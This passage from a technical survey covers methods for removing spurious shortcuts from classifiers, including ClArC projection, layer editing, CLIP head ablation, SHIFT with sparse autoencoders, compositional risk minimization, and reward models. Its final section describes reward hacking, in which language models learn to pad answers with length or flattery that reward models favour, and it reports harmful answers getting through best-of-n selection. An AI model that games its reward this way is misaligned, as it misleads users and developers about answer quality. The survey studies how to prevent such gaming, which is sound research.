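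$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the amount of the concept in h is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which contains none of the concept, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) works this way. Delzer and Bender explain that it takes v from a *concept activation vector*, a direction that captures the spurious feature. One way to find such a direction is to fit a linear classifier that separates examples with the feature from examples without it. This requires labels for the feature, but the method takes little compute. A-ClArC adds the direction to examples instead of removing it, and RR-ClArC penalizes the network's sensitivity to that direction.

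Projection does no harm to a core feature at right angles to v. Suppose instead that the core feature lies along u = (1, 0), which overlaps with v by 0.6. Projection turns it into (0.64, −0.48), which has a length of 0.8, so a fifth of the core signal is gone. In general, the remaining length is

$$\sqrt{1-(u^\top v)^2}$$

With an overlap of 0.95, only 31% is left. Refitting the classifier could compensate for a weaker signal, but not if the core direction coincided with v.

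When a spurious feature is correlated with the core feature in the data, the direction found for it is likely to overlap with the core feature. If nearly all the pictures with water show waterbirds, a classifier that separates water from land can also use the birds, and its direction will then contain part of the core feature. A balanced set of examples would reduce this problem, but it requires minority examples, such as waterbirds on land.

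In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) added a small pattern to some of the training images of one CIFAR-10 class, then measured accuracy on that class with and without the pattern. A network that ignores the pattern should be equally accurate in both cases.

| Method (cleaned images used) | Without pattern | With pattern | Gap |
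|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.4% | 100% | 5.6 |
| P-ClArC (20) | 16.9% | 17.1% | 0.2 |
| A-ClArC (20) | 76.8% | 79.3% | 2.6 |
| Yang and colleagues' edit (1) | 94.3% | 96.2% | 1.9 |
| Yang and colleagues' edit (20) | 94.3% | 94.4% | 0.1 |

P-ClArC nearly closed the gap, but only because the network now failed on both kinds of image. The network's accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 94.0% to 88.3%, which understates this failure. The pattern had appeared in only one class, so its direction may have been mostly the same as the direction for that class. Twenty cleaned images are also few for estimating a direction. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

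### Editing a layer with cleaned images

The method of Yang and colleagues changes how one layer responds to the pattern instead of removing a direction from every image. It needs pairs of images, one with the pattern and one without. A layer multiplies its input k by a matrix of weights W. If k* is the input from the image with the pattern, the method changes the weights to

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

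where C summarizes how the layer's usual inputs vary together. It chooses the vector Λ so that k* produces the output that the cleaned image would have produced. For any other input k, the output changes by Λ times k*ᵀC⁻¹k. That number is zero for inputs unrelated to k* in this sense, so the edit should leave most other responses alone.

The best layer to edit varies, so the program chooses one by using integrated gradients to trace how the network's score changes from the image with the pattern to the cleaned one. It computes how much of this change an edit at each layer could affect, edits the layer with the highest value, and repeats until the two scores are close enough or overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

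Yang and colleagues also tested the edit on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appeared only on benign cases. With ten pairs, the gap between images with and without patches fell from 26.0 to 1.5 points, while accuracy without patches barely changed, from 61.5% to 61.0%. Always editing the last layer left a gap of 4.5 points. They made the cleaned images by covering each patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture. The same method can't remove a patient's sex from an X-ray, so the edit is most practical where masks would also have worked.

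### Switching off attention heads in CLIP

One can also split a trained network into components, find out what each does and switch off the irrelevant ones, instead of looking for a direction that represents a known shortcut. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this for versions of CLIP built from *attention heads*, units that each gather information from different parts of the image. Each head adds a contribution to the final image vector. The last four layers matter most, and in the ViT-L model they contain 64 heads.

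CLIP places images and text in the same space, so text can describe what each head contributes:

1. Collect the head's contributions for many images.
2. From a pool of 3,498 descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT, choose the one along whose direction these contributions vary most.
3. Subtract that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, using the projection described above.
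4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions, up to 60 per head.

The top descriptions for one head were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", which suggests that it responds to shape. Other heads seemed to specialize in colour, counting or places. For Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions and picked the heads for locations. They replaced each of these heads' contributions with its average over many images, so it no longer varied with the background. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

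| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Original | Random heads | Location heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

The method needs no training or group labels. On ViT-L it gained 25 points, but the best random choice gained 10, so the descriptions account for perhaps 15 of the 25.

The largest model, ViT-H, improved least. Its accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 71.0% to 87.9%, but its accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. It had already misclassified many waterbirds on their usual background, so part of its problem was recognizing waterbirds, which removing location heads could not fix. Gandelsman and colleagues also note that some heads have no clear role, and that their analysis covers only what each head adds directly to the output. Information about the background can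 still reach the output through other heads.

### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

Individual neurons are often even harder to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector x as a combination of many more features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

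Each v_i is a fixed direction, f_i(x) is the amount of that feature in the input, b is a constant and ε(x) is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the f_i, which pushes most of them to zero.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to correct a text classifier. Their procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

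1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep those with a large effect.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features, using texts that activate it strongly and words that it makes more or less likely.
3. Set the features that the person judges irrelevant to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data.

Marks and colleagues tested the method on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, using the small language model Pythia-70M. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Of the 67 features that mattered to the classifier, they judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier without those 55 features on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

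| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

"Gender accuracy" measures how well the classifier's answers match gender instead of profession, so 50% is ideal. SHIFT with further training came within three points of training on balanced data, without any minority examples. The neurons worked much worse than the features, which supports using the autoencoder.

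Better autoencoders may make further training less important. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialized for the subject matter and reached 88.5% accuracy on the worst group without further training, compared with 76.0% for general autoencoders. After further training, the two types differed by only half a percentage point.

The evidence for images is weaker. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, 2025) trained autoencoders on each layer of a CLIP model and set to zero the features that were more active when the spurious attribute was present. In the best of twelve layers, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 22.4% to 24.6%. When they allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to four points, worst-group accuracy reached 36.6%.

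They also reversed the usual roles in CelebA, so the model had to predict gender and blond hair was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. If that group is the 180 blond men in the test set, the model classified six more photographs correctly.

Some newer models may rely too little on spurious features for such a method to help much. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a Waterbirds test of autoencoders because its three vision models did not seem to use the background as a shortcut.

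### Who decides which features are irrelevant

None of these methods can determine from the training data alone which features are irrelevant. Lee and colleagues assume that the easier feature is the spurious one. Müller and Berens, P-ClArC, and Joseph and colleagues rely on labels for the spurious feature. Gandelsman and colleagues rely on a person who reads descriptions or examples, as does SHIFT.

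Human judgement has the advantage that people can choose features by the purpose of the task instead of by statistics. This still works when the spurious correlation is perfect, and it allows people to exclude a stable but unwanted cue, as in toxicity detection. In the SHIFT experiment, features chosen by hand gave a worst-group accuracy 13 points higher than the same number of features chosen with gender labels.

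Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove shortcuts that nobody knew about beforehand. Their experiment only partly tests this, because they built a dataset around gender and then judged the features themselves. Someone who did not suspect gender might have kept some of the 55 features. Gandelsman and colleagues also knew about the Waterbirds backgrounds in advance, and their method can identify a shortcut only if the pool of descriptions includes one that roughly matches it.

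Reading features by hand also becomes impractical for large models. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated this step in two ways. The first uses a language model to identify features unrelated to the task. The second trains a classifier to predict the spurious feature and uses it to choose which features to remove. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, adopted the second method to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language-model judge. However, this method needs labels for the spurious feature, so it loses SHIFT's main advantage.

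Both works score the result by how much of the lost accuracy it recovers:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. By this formula, SHIFT without further training would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured average scores of only 0.17 with 10 features removed and 0.35 with 500, using the automatic version on a larger language model. The models, autoencoders and datasets differ, so this does not prove that people choose better, but the automatic version has yet to match the original result.

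Chanin also found that the score is a poor measure of the autoencoders themselves. With 500 features removed, the score fell as the autoencoders trained for longer, which would imply that training made them worse. On artificial data with known features, autoencoders that recovered those features better tended to score lower when many features were removed. A higher score therefore does not show that an autoencoder has separated core and spurious features more cleanly.

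## Adding up attribute scores to handle combinations absent from training

If the 56 waterbirds on land were missing from the Waterbirds training set, reweighting methods would have no examples of them to give more weight. A *compositional shift* is a change of this kind, in which the test data contain combinations of known attributes that were absent from training. Both attributes would still be known here, since the training set would contain waterbirds over water and landbirds on land. The definition also requires images of each combination to look alike in training and test, so only the frequencies of the combinations change.

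Cutting and pasting can create images of the missing group. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) splits the classifier's score without changing the images. Its method, CRM, learns one score for the bird and another for the background, then adds them to score a combination that never occurred in training.

### Additive energy models

CRM makes an assumption about how probable an image x is, given its label y and its spurious attribute a:

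$$\log p(x\mid y,a) = -E_1(x,y) - E_2(x,a) - \log Z(y,a)$$

Each E is an *energy*, a number that is low when the image fits the attribute. E₁(x, waterbird) should be low for any picture with a gull, and E₂(x, land) for any picture with a forest. The last term is the same for every image in a group and makes the probabilities of the group's images add up to 1. No single term depends on the image, the bird and the background together.

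Under this assumption, three groups determine the fourth:

1. Take the log-probability of the image as a landbird on land and subtract its log-probability as a landbird on water. The landbird energies cancel, which leaves the difference between land and water.
2. Add the log-probability of the image as a waterbird on water. The water energies cancel, which leaves the energies for waterbird and land.

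$$\log p(x\mid \text{waterbird, land}) = \log p(x\mid \text{landbird, land}) - \log p(x\mid \text{landbird, water}) + \log p(x\mid \text{waterbird, water}) + \text{constant}$$

The constant does not depend on the image, and it follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1.

This assumption is weaker than requiring the image itself to be a sum of parts. An object's shape, size and colour all affect the same pixels, so adding a picture of a shape to a picture of a colour would not reproduce the object. Mahajan and colleagues explain that additive energies work like a logical AND, with a separate term checking each attribute. Earlier theories of generalization to new combinations mostly assumed that the image or label was itself a sum of contributions from the attributes.

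### An example with four groups of points

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the method with points on a plane. Two attributes, z₁ and z₂, are each +1 or −1, and the points of each group form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around (z₁, z₂), with standard deviation 1 in each direction. The training data contain equal numbers of points from three groups and none from the group at (−1, −1).

The log-density of such a cloud is minus half the squared distance from its centre, plus a constant. A squared distance is a horizontal part plus a vertical part, so the additive assumption holds exactly. One can therefore work out the squared distance from the missing centre by using the other three:

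| Point | From (−1, +1) | From (+1, +1) | From (+1, −1) | From the missing centre (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 − 8 + 4 = 0 |
| (2, 0) | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 − 2 + 2 = 10 |

Both results are correct. When the task is to predict z₁, the most accurate classifier for the three seen groups is right for only about 46% of points from the missing group, because nearly all the nearby training points with a low z₂ have z₁ = +1. When the missing group is included and all four groups are treated as equally common, the best classifier uses only the horizontal position and is right for 84% of points in every group.

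### The discrete affine hull

The same arithmetic shows which combinations a given training set can reach. Write each combination as a list of zeros and ones, in the order waterbird, landbird, water, land. A waterbird on land is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and

$$(0,1,0,1) - (0,1,1,0) + (1,0,1,0) = (1,0,0,1)$$

The *discrete affine hull* of the seen combinations contains every combination whose list σ(z) is a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative:

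$$\sigma(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\sigma(z^{(i)}), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM gives the correct probabilities for test data whose combinations all lie in the hull. The proof requires the additive assumption to hold, the classifier to fit the seen groups perfectly, and the group frequencies in the test data to be known.

With two attributes, the hull can be found from a grid whose rows are labels and whose columns are values of the spurious attribute. Two cells seen in training belong to the same cluster if a chain of seen cells connects them, each sharing a row or column with the next. A cell is in the hull exactly when its row and its column both contain cells from the same cluster.

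Any three cells of the Waterbirds grid form one cluster, whose hull includes the fourth. If the correlation were perfect, only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land would be present. These two cells share neither a row nor a column, so both minority groups would lie outside the hull. Adding a function of the image to the waterbird energy and subtracting it from the water energy would then leave the total for waterbirds on water unchanged, while the total for waterbirds on land could take any value.

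Mahajan and colleagues use this argument to prove that a model can fit every seen group perfectly and still be wrong on groups outside the hull. CRM therefore needs training examples from at least one of the two minority groups, whereas Decompose-and-Compose can build examples of both from majority images.

With more attributes, the hull can grow very quickly. If there are m attributes with d values each, there are dᵐ combinations, but m(d − 1) + 1 well-chosen ones are enough to reach them all. If the seen combinations are a random sample, the hull contains everything with a probability of at least 1 − 1/c after about

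$$2cd\,(m + 1 + \ln d)$$

draws. For ten attributes with ten values each, 91 well-chosen combinations or about 2,660 random ones (for a probability of 90%) would cover all ten billion. The number of draws grows linearly with the number of attributes and slightly faster than linearly with the number of values. Real datasets seldom omit combinations at random, so this guarantee may not apply to them, but anyone can check the hull directly from a list of the seen combinations.

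### Training the classifier

A direct use of the theory would require a model of the probability of every possible image, which is very hard to train. CRM avoids this by training a classifier:

1. Count how often each combination occurs in the training set.
2. Train a network with one output for each attribute value, which makes four outputs for Waterbirds. The score of each seen combination is

$$F(x,y,a) = -E_1(x,y) - E_2(x,a) + \log p(y,a) - B(y,a)$$

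where p(y,a) is the combination's share of the training set and B is a learned constant that takes the place of log Z. The network learns to predict the whole combination, not just the label.

3. Recompute the constant for every combination, including the missing one.
4. When classifying new images, replace log p(y,a) with the same value for every combination, which treats them all as equally common. Then add the probabilities of "waterbird on land" and "waterbird on water" to get the probability of "waterbird".

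Step 3 is necessary because no training image can determine B for a group that has no images. In theory, the constant is the logarithm of a sum over all possible images, which nobody could compute. CRM estimates it from the n training images:

$$B^*(y,a) = \log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\big(-E_1(x_i,y)-E_2(x_i,a)\big)}{\sum_{(y',a')\ \text{seen}}\exp F(x_i,y',a')}$$

The denominator is larger for kinds of images that are common in the training set. Dividing by it stops those images from dominating the average, so the result approximates the sum over all images.

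### Results with a group missing

To create compositional shifts, Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from the training and validation sets of standard benchmarks and kept the full test sets. They therefore also chose the settings of every method without any examples of the missing group. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, together with three larger tests:

- **MultiNLI**, the collection of sentence pairs with negation words as the spurious feature, has three labels: the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Moment Alignment* (2025) lists 206,175 training pairs in six groups. The smallest, in which the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first, has 1,521.
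- **CivilComments** consists of online comments that are either toxic or not. The spurious attribute is which of eight demographic identities a comment mentions, such as female, Muslim or Black, so there are 16 groups.
- **NICO++** has 60 classes in six kinds of surroundings. Only 337 of the 360 combinations have enough images for training, so 23 are missing from the start. With so few gaps, all of them lie in the hull as long as every class appears at least once.

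The methods that came closest were logit correction (LC) and supervised logit adjustment (sLA). Both add a term for the training frequencies to the network's scores during training, so that the network does not have to learn those frequencies from the images. The figures below are worst-group accuracies, averaged over the choice of missing group except for NICO++.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | LC | sLA | CRM |
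|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 75.5% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 81.8% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.4% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 65.6% | 67.9% |
| NICO++ | 35.3% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 33.0% | 40.3% |

CRM has the highest figure on every dataset, but some of the margins are small. Its lead over sLA on Waterbirds is 1.4 points, about the standard error of either result. On NICO++, another method, VREx, reached 37.3%, and both its result and CRM's have standard errors of 4.3 points. The NICO++ test set averages only 49 images per combination, so a three-point difference in the worst group may amount to one or two images.

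The evidence is strongest on CelebA, where CRM beat Group DRO by 14 points. The averages hide large differences between the groups:

| Missing group | ERM | Group DRO | sLA | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 67.0% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 83.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 28.0% | 11.7% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 38.3% | 67.0% | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 38.7% | 31.0% | 69.0% | 75.0% |
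| Women without blond hair | 37.7% | 75.0% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| Men without blond hair | 86.7% | 72.7% | 71.3% | 85.0% |
| Blond women | 4.0% | 71.7% | 21.3% | 73.3% |
| Blond men | 27.7% | 51.7% | 54.7% | 88.0% |

With no blond men in training, CRM reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, a point below its result with all four groups. Decompose-and-Compose reached only 81.9% with blond men in the training set, although CRM had the advantage of a gender label for every training image. CRM probably does so well on blond men because, unlike cutting and pasting, it can learn about short hair from men and about blond hair from women.

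Leaving waterbirds on land out of training hurt CRM almost as little, lowering its score from 86.0% to 83.7%. When landbirds on water were left out, sLA did better than CRM, though both results varied by three or four points between runs. sLA may work at all with a group missing because it learns mainly from the background on which both kinds of bird still appear. On the other background, where only one kind remains, the training frequencies alone already give the correct label.

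On the text dataset MultiNLI, ordinary training (ERM) had a worst-group accuracy of 68.0% with all groups present but averaged 7.5% with one missing, far below the 33% that guessing among three labels would give. CRM fell from 74.7% to 58.7%. In its worst case, CRM scored 31.0%, also below guessing, but LC and sLA scored only about 20% with the same group missing.

### The effect of the constants and the assumed frequencies

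Mahajan and colleagues also tested CRM without recomputing the constants. Worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds, from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA and from 58.7% to 30.4% on MultiNLI. Adding up the attribute scores is therefore not enough, because the sum for a missing group also needs the right constant to be comparable with the sums for other groups.

The assumption of equal group frequencies also matters, with the usual trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy. When CRM used the actual group frequencies of the CelebA test set, average accuracy rose from 91.1% to 94.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 34.1%. On Waterbirds, where the test groups are closer in size, the same change lowered worst-group accuracy only to 75.2%.

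CRM has less to offer when no group is missing:

| Worst-group accuracy, all groups present | Best rival | CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.7% (sLA) | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 91.0% (Group DRO) | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 80.7% (Group DRO) | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI | 74.3% (LC) | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 67.3% (LC) | 70.0% |

The additive form may explain the lower scores on the image datasets. It lets CRM handle a group missing from training, but it also prevents the classifier from using anything specific to one combination, even when training includes examples of it.

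### More attributes and the need for labels

The additive form should be most useful when there are many attributes, because each new attribute adds only one term. Mahajan and colleagues tested this by adding eyeglasses, hats and earrings to hair colour and gender in CelebA, which gives 32 groups. The other methods had to treat the 16 combinations of the four spurious attributes as separate values of a single attribute. With one group missing from training, CRM's worst-group accuracy averaged 63.2%, compared with 34.3% for LC, the best of the other methods.

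The size of this lead is uncertain. When no group was missing, LC scored 52.0% with a standard error of 26.1 points over three runs, which suggests that the smallest groups contain only a few test images.

CRM's main practical limitation is that, like Group DRO, it needs a label for every attribute of every training image. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest inferring the spurious attributes first, as some methods already do when all groups are present, but they leave that for future work.

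CRM can also carry an unlabelled shortcut over to the new combination. For example, if waterbird pictures had an unnoticed watermark, the network could use it in its waterbird score.

### When attributes interact

The additive assumption fails if two attributes interact, meaning that their combination has properties that neither attribute shows elsewhere. For example, real gulls may stand on land and swim at sea, so a photograph of a gull on land may differ from anything one could predict from the other three groups. Waterbirds is a poor test of this problem because its images are composites. The log-probability of each image should be close to the sum of the log-probabilities of the bird and the background, so the benchmark nearly satisfies CRM's assumption by design. CelebA provides better evidence because its portraits are real photographs.

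Some combinations of attributes seem harder than the attributes alone. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that particular pairs of attributes caused failures in most of the models it tested and across several datasets. It suggests that interactions between the attributes may be the cause, but does not establish this.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved that, under standard training, a network can generalize to unseen combinations in a stable way only if each image's vector is a sum of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. They found this structure only partly present in the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. Models with more of it generalized better to unseen combinations.

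Image generators have similar problems. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) found that diffusion models trained on limited data do not keep attributes independent, as composition requires. When asked for an unseen combination of hair colour and gender, they got the gender wrong or blended the attributes incorrectly. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that adding up the scores of models that each place one object at a particular location often produced a picture with no objects.

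The training data cannot reveal an interaction that affects only the missing group. In the example with four groups of points, suppose the missing group were centred on (1, −3) instead of (−1, −1). The three training groups would be unchanged, so CRM would draw the same boundary, but it would predict z₁ correctly for only 16% of the missing group.

Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, prove a general version of this result for regression, the prediction of a number. Their main application is to materials in which two chemical elements have never occurred together. If g is a formula that fits the existing measurements, and x_A and x_B are the amounts of the two elements, then

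$$g(x) + \lambda\, x_A x_B$$

fits them equally well for any λ, because the product is zero whenever either element is absent. More measurements of the same kind cannot determine λ. Agreement between several models is no reassurance either, since they may all make the same assumption about the missing combination. In their experiments, disagreement between models was a poor guide to which pairs of elements would be hard to predict.

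Stronger assumptions can make some interactions predictable. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study problems such as predicting the effect of a drug combination from tests of each drug alone. In a simple case of their model, the outcome is

$$Y = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + g(\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \eta)$$

where g is a curved function, so that the drugs interact, and η is random variation. Because the variation enters inside g, repeated tests of a single drug reveal the shape of g over a wider range than the doses alone would cover. Under further conditions, including that the interaction part always rises or always falls with the underlying noise, this is enough to determine the effect of the combination. The method predicts a number from a few measured inputs, and nobody can assume that photographs follow such a formula.

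Collecting a few examples of the missing combination is a more dependable remedy. Sevi and Laulainen show that if the unknown interaction consists of r possible terms, the error after m well-chosen measurements is proportional to r/m when m is at least r. With 20 joint measurements per pair of elements, they could rank the pairs by difficulty but could not reliably estimate the size of the errors.

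## Shortcuts in reward models and vision-language models

Developers of chatbots often train a *reward model*, a network that scores a language model's answers, on pairs of answers that people have compared. A common version gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r, and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

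If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, or have it write several and keep the highest-scoring one.

The best-known shortcut in reward models is length. In the training data used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), about 60% of the preferred answers were the longer of the two, so always picking the longer answer would be right about 60% of the time. Bold type, bullet points, emojis, stock opening phrases and flattery can work the same way. Such a shortcut can do more damage than one in an image classifier. A classifier's shortcut does not change the images it is given, but a language model trained with a reward model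 learns to write longer answers if length raises its score. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

### Pairing prompts with answers to other prompts

The method of Liu and colleagues, also called RRM (for robust reward model), recombines prompts and answers much as Decompose-and-Compose recombines birds and backgrounds:

1. For each prompt, take its preferred and rejected answers, plus both answers to each of two other random prompts.
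2. Keep the original pair with its original label.
3. Pair each of the two on-topic answers with each of the four off-topic ones, and label the on-topic answer the winner. This gives eight pairs.
4. Pair the off-topic answers with one another and label each pair a tie. This gives six more.
5. Train an ordinary reward model on the original pairs and run it on a random half of the new ones. Keep those for which its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2.
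6. Train a new reward model on the original and remaining new pairs.

For a prompt about boiling eggs, a short answer about eggs would beat a long, neatly formatted answer about mortgages. Before the filter in step 5, the on-topic and off-topic answers in step 3 have the same mix of preferred and rejected answers, so the winner is longer only about half the time and length doesn't help predict which answer wins.

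However, the original pairs remain in the data, and length still predicts the winner among them. A network could learn to choose the on-topic answer when only one is on topic and the longer answer when both are, which would fit the new pairs perfectly and keep the old shortcut. Qraitem and colleagues described a similar problem with generated images. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their method removes the influence of features such as length, but the proof assumes independence relations that the original pairs may violate, so experiments are needed to show whether the method works in practice.

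The reward model was Gemma-2-9B, a small open language model, trained on a set of preference pairs expanded from 700,000 to 2.4 million. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

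RRM gained most on Chat Hard, where the ordinary model scored close to chance. Its loss on reasoning is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that features unrelated to the prompt matter less in mathematics and code. That might explain why RRM didn't improve on reasoning, but not why its score fell by four points.

They also used each reward model to train a language model, then had a judge compare its answers with GPT-4's. RRM raised the win rate only from 41.1% to 43.3%, but it raised the length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. Average length fell 29%, from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, so most of the benefit came from giving answers of similar quality in less text. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, gave even shorter answers (1,559 characters) and a length-adjusted win rate of 48.3%. The ties added little to RRM, whose length-adjusted win rate was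 51.7% without them.

In a test of a different shortcut, "Sure, here is the response:" was added to a tenth of the preferred training answers. When the models chose among new answers, some of which began with the phrase, RRM favoured those answers less than the ordinary reward model did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that pairing prompts with answers to other prompts is effective.

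### Editing one quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, divide the qualities of an answer into relevant ones, such as accuracy, and irrelevant ones, such as length. Their method, Crome, edits only the relevant ones, because nobody can list every irrelevant quality that a reward model might exploit:

1. Ask a language model to name five qualities that matter for the question.
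2. For each quality, have it rewrite the preferred answer to be worse in that respect and the rejected answer to be better, changing as little else as possible. In each pair of original and edited answers, the better version wins.
3. Attach pairs of original and edited answers to an unrelated question, and label them ties.
4. Filter the new pairs as in RRM, then train on them together with the original ones.

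If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the intended loss for a tie is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest when the scores are equal. (The published training formula has an extra minus sign, which would push them apart.)

In one of their examples, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Both answers contain a table that lists greenhouse gases and land use. The preferred answer explains how each causes warming, while the rejected one omits this and refers to a "Table 1" that does not exist. The language model named accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the relevant qualities. These are some of the resulting pairs, with the last one showing how step 3 would reuse a pair:

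| Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | Preferred answer, in which the gases trap heat | Less accurate version, in which they "make the sky brighter" | First wins |
| Global warming | Preferred answer | Same content without the table | First wins |
| Global warming | Preferred answer | Wordier version | First wins |
| Global warming | Rejected answer with the greenhouse effect explained | Rejected answer | First wins |
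| Unrelated | Rejected answer with the greenhouse effect explained | Rejected answer | Tie |

The fourth pair could teach the model to prefer longer answers, because the better answer is also longer. The tie counters this, because extra length doesn't make an off-topic answer any better. The wordier version counters it more strongly, because it is on topic and longer but still loses. RRM creates no pairs of this kind, so Crome is better placed to stop the model from choosing the longer answer whenever both are on topic.

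Srivastava and colleagues trained all three reward models below on the same 60,000 original pairs, again using Gemma-2-9B. reWordBench changes the wording or layout of RewardBench items without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding quotation marks. Because reWordBench was not public, they rebuilt it from its description.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
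|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| New pairs from the training source | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

On pairs like those in training (last row), Crome was slightly worse than the others, so an ordinary validation set would miss the improvement. Its advantage also varied with the reward model's design. When the model scored each answer separately instead of comparing two directly, Crome trailed RRM by 3.3 points on Chat Hard.

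Some of the gain probably comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that writes the edits, since its edits can carry information about what makes an answer good. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the edits, Crome's average lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

Crome did not eliminate bad preferences either. In a safety test, each reward model chose among several answers to harmful requests. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. A reward model that favored safe answers should do better with more candidates, so both were still rewarding something other than safety.

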